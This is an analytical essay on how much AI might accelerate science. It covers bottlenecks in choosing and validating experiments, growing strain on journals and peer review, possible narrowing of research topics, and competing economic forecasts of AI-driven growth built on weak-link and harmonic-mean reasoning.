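If robots and factories did multiply, laboratories could run far more experiments, and AI would propose even more. Somebody would have to choose among the proposals, work out what the results show and decide whether to act on them. DeBardeleben argues that once reasoning is abundant, the scarce things will be the selection of worthwhile questions, the validation of claims, and decisions for which an institution is accountable, along with access to the physical world. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion".

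### What becomes scarce

A laboratory has to decide which ideas its AI agents should use computing power on, and then which few proposals get time on an instrument. Mistakes in the second choice are more serious, because nobody can get a wasted week of beam time back. Proposals ranked one by one may also share a wrong assumption. If the ten best all assume that a material fails by cracking, and it really fails by corroding, all ten experiments may be wasted. DeBardeleben therefore wants facilities to reserve some time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of a programme.

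People also choose what AI systems aim for, and they tend to pick targets that are easy to measure. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of battery materials. A system set up to improve how well a material conducts ions will do that even if the real obstacle is that nobody can manufacture the material.

To validate a claim, someone has to trace it back to the measurements, check the analysis and judge how well the evidence supports it. AI agents may produce claims faster than scientists can validate them. AI models can check one another, but models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

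The last limit is the authority to decide. An AI system might estimate that an experiment has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, but someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable and be accountable for the decision, as drug regulators do now. DeBardeleben thinks current AI agents can't take on that role because their future doesn't depend on how they behave.

### Why wouldn't AI do the choosing and checking?

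DeBardeleben himself raises the objection that selection and validation are mostly reasoning, which he assumes machines do better and more cheaply than people. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority of an institution.

This is right, but it gives up part of his claim. If a laboratory can't validate a result because a measurement is missing, the limit is one he already counts under physical access. If it can't choose between two experiments because its managers disagree about its aims, the limit is authority. AI would reduce the labour needed for the rest of selection and validation. Some of this work is already quick, as with the Riemann proof, which computers checked in about a day.

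A better reason to expect a shortage, at least for a while, is that a laboratory needs to know whether an AI system chooses experiments well before relying on its choices. To find out, the laboratory has to run some of the experiments the system rejected as well as some it recommended. If each takes a year, building up a record will take years, and people will keep checking the system's choices in the meantime.

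People can also decide to use authority differently, but they can't get a missing measurement just by deciding to. A committee can meet every week instead of every three months, or let agents run low-risk experiments without asking. DeBardeleben accepts that agents could do low-risk work on their own, so waiting for institutions to decide would probably slow mainly the work where mistakes are expensive or dangerous.

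### More papers, but not more progress?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say they think making research easier to produce could do harm even before machines reason better than people. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by every measure they could find. They compare using AI to produce papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

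Researchers have no agreed unit of scientific progress, so they rely on five indirect measures, from work by Park, Milojevic, Collison and Nielsen, Clancy, and Bloom.

| Measure | Finding | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that later authors cite without citing the older work behind them (Park) | The number of these "disruptive" papers a year is roughly constant | Citation habits have changed, and AlphaFold doesn't count as disruptive |
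| Different phrases in the titles of papers (Milojevic) | Growth stopped in the early 2000s | A new idea may not need a new phrase |
| Scientists' comparisons of Nobel-winning discoveries (Collison and Nielsen) | Those of the 1910s and the 1980s seem about equally important | It compares the best work of each decade, not the amount of good work |
| Share of Nobel-winning work published in the previous 20 years (Clancy) | It fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015 | Prize committees may be taking longer to recognise good work |
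| Growth in chip density, crop yields and life expectancy per researcher (Bloom) | Growth is steady or slower despite many more researchers | Steady percentage growth means ever larger absolute gains |

The last problem is serious. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, progress is constant by Bloom's measure, although each doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier ones together. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every measure has flaws. They also say it is much clearer that progress has slowed per researcher than that it has slowed overall.

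Even a clear slowdown per paper wouldn't show that the papers caused it, because science would look the same if the remaining problems were harder. Narayanan and Kapoor think harder problems can at best explain a slowdown within a field, because new fields such as genetics keep bringing easy ones. They put more weight on limited attention, citing Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes a great many papers, its researchers keep citing the famous ones and it is harder for new ideas to get noticed. The biomedical researchers who worried about their community's ability to absorb new tools had a similar concern.

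The toll booth comparison supports only the weaker half of their argument, that AI might not speed science up. More lanes would lengthen the queue, but the booth would still let through the same number of cars. AI would slow science down only if it slowed the booth itself, which it would do by crowding out new ideas or filling the literature with errors. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and peer reviewers hardly ever look at a paper's code.

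They also describe how William Thurston's quick success drove other mathematicians away from the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Thurston proved many of the main theorems as a young man, and other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He thought that plenty of interesting questions remained, but there was less credit to win by working on them. AI could have the same effect on any field whose famous problems it solves.

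A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders' predictions it responds to are about very different future systems. The objection is fair, because a system that could read and assess every new paper would not be limited by attention. The essay's argument is therefore strongest for the years when AI writes many of the papers and people still have to judge them.

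### What AI has done to journals

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They used word patterns in abstracts to detect when an author first wrote with a language model, and compared that author's output with that of similar authors who hadn't used one. Those who had used one posted 36% more papers in a repository mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in one for biology and 60% more in one for the social sciences.

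The study can't establish that the language models caused the increase. An author counts as an adopter only from the first paper that shows signs of AI, so authors may appear to adopt AI at times when they are writing a lot anyway. The data also end before models that reason at length arrived.

More papers mean more work for editors and reviewers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science* and 10,389 reviews, from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25, and papers with AI writing accounted for nearly all of the rise. The table covers submissions made after ChatGPT launched. The team scored these submissions with a commercial AI detector.

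| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

Editors had to read about 32 papers from the bottom row for each revision they invited, compared with about eight from the top row. They rejected most of the heavily AI-written papers without sending them for review, so these made up only about 6% of the papers reviewers received. At this journal, the extra work has fallen mainly on editors.

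The table doesn't show that using AI makes a paper worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps weaker or less experienced authors use AI more. The table also covers only one journal, in management research. The editors on a panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) had noticed more submissions too, but their observations didn't establish that the increases had the same cause or the same effect on quality.

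Reviewers were already hard to find before AI made the shortage worse. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of review invitations that led to a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry data in which the share of invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024.

### When cheaper papers mean less knowledge

Achim also built a mathematical model of how peer review could slow down when research becomes easier to produce. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious each submission is. As long as ambitious projects take a lot of effort, weak researchers don't find it worth imitating strong ones, so ambition is a useful sign of quality. When AI makes such projects easy, ambition no longer separates strong researchers from weak ones. The editor can demand even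 broader projects, which take longer to review, or else has to treat good and bad work more alike. In the second case, reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers and volunteer less of it.

In the model, beyond a certain point, cheaper research stops increasing verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor follows the best possible policy. But if the editor can observe quality directly, cheaper research never reduces verified knowledge. Whether checking becomes the new limit therefore depends on whether AI gets as good at judging papers as it is at writing them. The model doesn't estimate how close any real journal is to the turning point.

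There is some evidence that editors are losing a useful sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers written with it.

Evidence that AI can replace the lost sign is weaker. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), AI generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference, so some reviewers already have AI write their reviews. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written reviews were of lower quality than human ones and focused more on theory and less on data. That result reflects the tools reviewers happened to use, and a system built and tested for reviewing might do much better.

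### Does AI narrow the range of topics?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked at 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. The AI users may already have been more productive or better funded. The gap remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but the team says it can't fully establish the cause.

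The researchers measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measuring how much ground a random batch of papers covers. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests many people were working near a popular result without building on each other's work. The AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data.

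The comparison by Hao and colleagues doesn't show that AI is shrinking the range of topics scientists study, although they describe the result that way. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so if they cluster around a few subjects while other scientists work as before, science as a whole hardly gets narrower. The finding would matter much more if most scientists came to use AI in the same way.

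Language models may have a different effect, at least on what people read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted them were 12% more likely to cite books, and cited papers that were slightly newer and less famous. The two studies don't contradict each other, because an author can read more widely and still choose a popular topic.

AI agents may also converge on the same choices when they can see what others have chosen. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), 500 agents independently picked papers to read from a list of 114, and chose 90 different papers in total. Another 500 agents, who could see what others had chosen, picked only 73. A laboratory that uses many agents to select its experiments might therefore do better to hide each agent's choices from the others.

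### Is science short of new concepts?

Narrow searching would matter most if progress depended on ideas that lie outside the search. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress often does depend on such ideas. Before plate tectonics, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and they would not have learned that continents move from any number of papers on cooling. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI will similarly improve the predictions of today's mistaken theories so much that nobody replaces the theories.

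Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on ten million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well but didn't learn the law of gravity. DeBardeleben describes a similar limit in an AI system that generated hypotheses by linking concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no longer getting further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between concepts.

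The historical examples are less convincing. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists rejected the idea because they lacked the measurements to support it until surveys of the ocean floor in the 1950s and 1960s provided strong evidence. Accuracy also mattered more in astronomy than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best attempt for Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. His ellipses made the Sun-centred model much more accurate than its rivals.

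More cases like Wegener's, or major discoveries made by combining existing ideas, would count against the claim that concepts are what science lacks. AI made some discoveries of the second kind in mathematics in 2026, when it solved open problems by combining known results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't yet evidence for either side, because nobody understands it well enough to say whether it contains a new concept.

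Even if concepts are scarce, AI might be able to supply them. We could test this by training a language model only on texts from before 1907, when Einstein began work on general relativity, and asking it to explain the oddity in Mercury's orbit. If it came up with curved space and time, that would show that AI could produce at least one great concept. We would learn less from a failure, because there may not be enough text from before 1907 to train a good model.

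## How much faster would science as a whole go?

Forecasts for science as a whole range from hardly any change within ten years to a century of progress in ten years. They differ partly because forecasters measure different things and start counting at different times, so each forecast needs to be read alongside the forecaster's assumptions about AI.

### The forecasts and their premises

Amodei's estimate of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years covers biology and medicine, including neuroscience. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period. The period starts when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs experiments through a computer and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. AI systems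 have since proved unsolved theorems, which was one of his tests, but those that couldn't write one satisfactory paper on Carnegie Mellon's open problems were well short of his other tests.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress will happen in a decade. They define technological progress very broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. The decade would begin soon after AI can do almost all the cognitive work of research, which they think is likely within two decades of 2025. In their model, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the ten years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical limits, and still expect AI to exceed it by a wide margin.

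Two Stanford economists, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, are much more cautious. (Charles Jones is not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research appeared earlier.) Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) simulates growth in American incomes, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. An infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies, but the model still predicts extremely fast growth in the years before.

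Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise GDP by at most 0.9% in total over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues point out that he left out AI's effect through science because he thought large advances there were unlikely within that time. His figure therefore assumes that this effect is small, so it can't be used as evidence for that. His estimate of AI's other effects is disputed. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated a productivity gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's work.

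Agrawal and colleagues divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing, and expect AI to help most with designs, as AlphaFold does. They assume that human judgment will remain essential for about ten years, especially where data are sparse. They don't forecast a single speed-up, but they would call a doubling of economic growth from 2% to 4% "transformational".

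The last column of the table gives each forecast as a multiple of the normal rate, which is 2% growth a year for the economic forecasts.

| Forecast | What speeds up | What AI can do | Period | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | Outperform the best scientists, in millions of copies | 5–10 years after such AI arrives | About 10 times |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology as a whole | Almost all cognitive research, with rapid further growth | The decade after that point | 10 times or more |
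| Jones and Tonetti, history continues | American incomes | Automate tasks at the pace of the past | To 2075 | 1.25 times by the end |
| Jones and Tonetti, computing everywhere | American incomes | Automate every industry as fast as computing | To about 2060 | No limit by the end |
| Acemoglu | GDP, without effects through science | Take over some existing tasks | Ten years from 2024 | At most 1.05 times |
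| Agrawal and colleagues | Science, unevenly | Assist scientists who supply the judgment | About ten years | No figure |

A forecast about incomes can't directly contradict one about biology. Laboratories could make discoveries ten times as fast for a decade while incomes hardly changed, because companies would still have to build factories and persuade people to buy the products.

### Weak links

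In his essay *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. He explains this with "weak links", tasks that limit total output however well everything else goes. His slides for a February talk include the example of the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

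Agrawal and colleagues calculate that unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by only 50%, because cognitive labour accounts for about a third of GDP and 1/(1 − ⅓) is 1.5. The calculation assumes that the economy keeps making today's goods with today's methods. If unlimited thinking also led to better robots, output could keep rising.

Jones and Tonetti include this possibility. In their model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. The acceleration is slow because people still do some of the tasks and improve much more slowly than machines. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while the machines doing them kept improving, 87% of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

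Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution below 1, so their simulations don't test whether weak links exist. As independent support, they cite Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. That is close to the 0.5 in Benjamin Jones's main examples, but it describes the production of goods and may not apply to research.

Jones and Tonetti's measurements are also uncertain. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". In the January version of their paper, machines had improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people. The March version lowered this figure to three. The January version put output only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Even with full automation, incomes took about two centuries to become infinite, according to a summary from Princeton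 (2026). The date of 2060 comes from the March version, which added the scenario based on the computer industry.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even that scenario is too slow. The post reports that growth in the scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine.

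### Slow steps, then slow fields

Benjamin Jones argues that slow steps hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back science as a whole. He calls this the "double bottleneck".

Suppose thinking is a third of the work in half of all fields, and AI makes it free. By Amdahl's law, those fields go 1.5 times as fast. The other half do nearly all their work on computers and go 100 times as fast. If all fields have equal weight and combine by a harmonic mean, the speed-up of the whole is

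1 / (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/1.5) ≈ 3.

For example, an invention might need 100 months of work in a fast field and then 100 months in a slow one. With cheap cognitive labour, the fast part would take one month and the slow part 67, so the invention would take 68 months instead of 200.

Making the fast fields 1,000 times as fast would save less than another month. Speeding up the slow fields by a factor of 3 instead of 1.5 would raise the total speed-up from 3 to 5.8. A laboratory robot that speeds up cell biology a little could therefore increase the total speed-up more than a much better mathematician could.

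Benjamin Jones thinks health works similarly, because people depend on many organs and the failure of any one can kill them. Demographers estimate that ending all cancer deaths would add only about three years to American life expectancy, since most people saved would later die of something else. To extend life greatly, medicine would have to make progress against heart disease, stroke, dementia and many other conditions too.

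His second bottleneck is the "cost disease", which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and people may spend less on them in total. American farming now produces less than 1% of GDP, partly because people don't eat ten times as much when food becomes ten times easier to grow. Industries that improve more slowly then make up more of the economy, so overall growth depends more on their progress.

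### When the harmonic mean is the wrong average

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields rather than on the slowest ones, so there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. With an ordinary average, the speed-up in the example is about 51 times instead of 3.

The ordinary average is the right measure for counting discoveries, because slow drug trials don't make a new theorem count for less. It is less convincing as a measure of a century of progress. The paper's own list of the last century's advances includes penicillin, jet aircraft, digital computers and Gödel's theorems, and a decade with 50 times as much mathematics but no new medicines would be a poor match for that. The paper notes in a footnote that average rates across fields don't translate simply into productivity growth, because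 a sector that improves quickly can shrink.

A harmonic mean underestimates the overall speed-up when a fast field provides a way around a slow one, as AlphaFold did for many biologists who needed a protein's shape. In the example, if simulation took over half of the slow fields' work, three-quarters of all the work would go 100 times as fast, and the total speed-up would rise from 3 to 5.7.

Equal weights may be wrong too, since an engineer designing a solar panel doesn't need results from CERN's next collider. If only a tenth of the work behind an invention is in slow fields, the invention arrives about 13 times as fast.

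The harmonic mean can also overestimate the speedup. Suppose two teams work at the same time on equally long parts of a project, both of which must be finished. If one team goes 100 times as fast and the other 1.5 times, the project goes only 1.5 times as fast.

Agrawal and colleagues instead multiply the productivities of the stages of research. If testing became half as productive, science would too, but a tenfold gain in design would make science ten times as productive even if testing stayed the same. The formula sets no limit on how much improving one stage can speed up science, so their caution about bottlenecks comes more from their assumptions about what AI can do at each stage than from the formula.

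### Why an initial burst may fade

All these multiples describe the initial speed-up. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that progress per researcher has been falling for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Bloom team's estimate that the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. By 2020, each researcher was therefore contributing about a twentieth as much to the growth rate as in 1930.

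The usual explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Benjamin Jones notes that progress could also make later progress easier, by giving scientists more to build on. But Bloom's evidence suggests that running out of easy ideas outweighs this benefit, both for computer chips and for the economy as a whole. Jones therefore expects a surge in AI's abilities to have larger effects at first than later.

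The fading could be fast. Suppose AI makes technology advance ten times as fast overnight and then stops improving, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at its usual 4% a year. With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom's work, the results are:

| Decade after the jump | Progress, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| First | 50 |
| Second | 24 |
| Third | 18 |

In the long run, technology would be about 77 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but it would be advancing at the old pace again.

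MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a century of progress in the first decade because they think AI would keep improving. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year. Without physical limits, this would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

They also discuss a less favourable model, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work that they can do in parallel. Each tenfold increase in research effort then adds the same amount to the rate of progress. A ten-millionfold increase raises annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, or 13 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that with that allowance, the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear. The forecast becomes doubtful even with the same assumptions about AI, because more of the work has to happen in sequence.

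The historical figures may understate how much AI would help in one respect. Ekerdt and Wu, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, argue that the most able people become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. They think this accounts for about half of what looks like researchers duplicating one another's work. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able, so adding more of them wouldn't lower the average.

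### Is 2.6% growth a disappointment?

Benjamin Jones thinks AI could matter without making progress ten times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year, which multiplies living standards roughly 15-fold in 150 years. At 2.6% a year, they would rise about 50-fold in the same time. People in the 2170s would then be more than three times as rich as they would be at 1.8%, and their technologies might be as hard for us to imagine as ours would have been for people in 1870.

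Going from 1.8% to 2.6% is a 44% speed-up. This is a modest target in the sense that it is possible in his model even if AI takes over none of people's research tasks.

Sustaining a 44% boost for 150 years is much harder than reaching it once. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a one-time boost would fade, as the tenfold one would. In the same model, sustaining the 44% boost would require research effort to grow by about 5.8% a year instead of 4%, or roughly 4,700-fold in total. Even the old rate of progress would require about 360 times as much research effort, and the number of human researchers won't grow that much.

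AI might therefore be needed just to keep growth at its current rate, which is one of Charles Jones's scenarios. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet never raised American growth much above 2% for long, but Jones suggests they may have kept it from slowing. If AI did the same, it could be enormously valuable without visibly speeding up growth.

### Where the forecasters really disagree

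*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. We can check this by assuming the same AI for both sides. In the earlier example of a laboratory where thinking became 100 times cheaper, research went 25 times as fast under MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption about substitution, but only 3.3 times as fast under Benjamin Jones's if the laboratory couldn't buy more experiments. In that case, research would not have gone ten times as fast even if thinking had been free. Changing this one assumption therefore makes a century of progress in a decade go from likely to impossible, unless the physical side of research also expands.

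Coey therefore seems right about the first decade after powerful AI. How well extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments explains more of the gap than how clever the AI is. Acemoglu's low figure, however, comes mainly from leaving science out and expecting AI to take over few tasks by 2034.

Over several decades, the pace of automation matters at least as much as weak links do. Jones and Tonetti assume weak links in both of their March scenarios, yet growth is 2.5% in 2075 in one and explodes in 2060 in the other. A weak link holds back the total only until somebody automates it or finds a way round it. Amodei also expects bottlenecks to limit AI heavily at first, so he and Charles Jones differ mainly over how long the bottlenecks will last. In his February talk, Charles Jones said he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990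 and 2020, even if the changes take 30 years instead of five.
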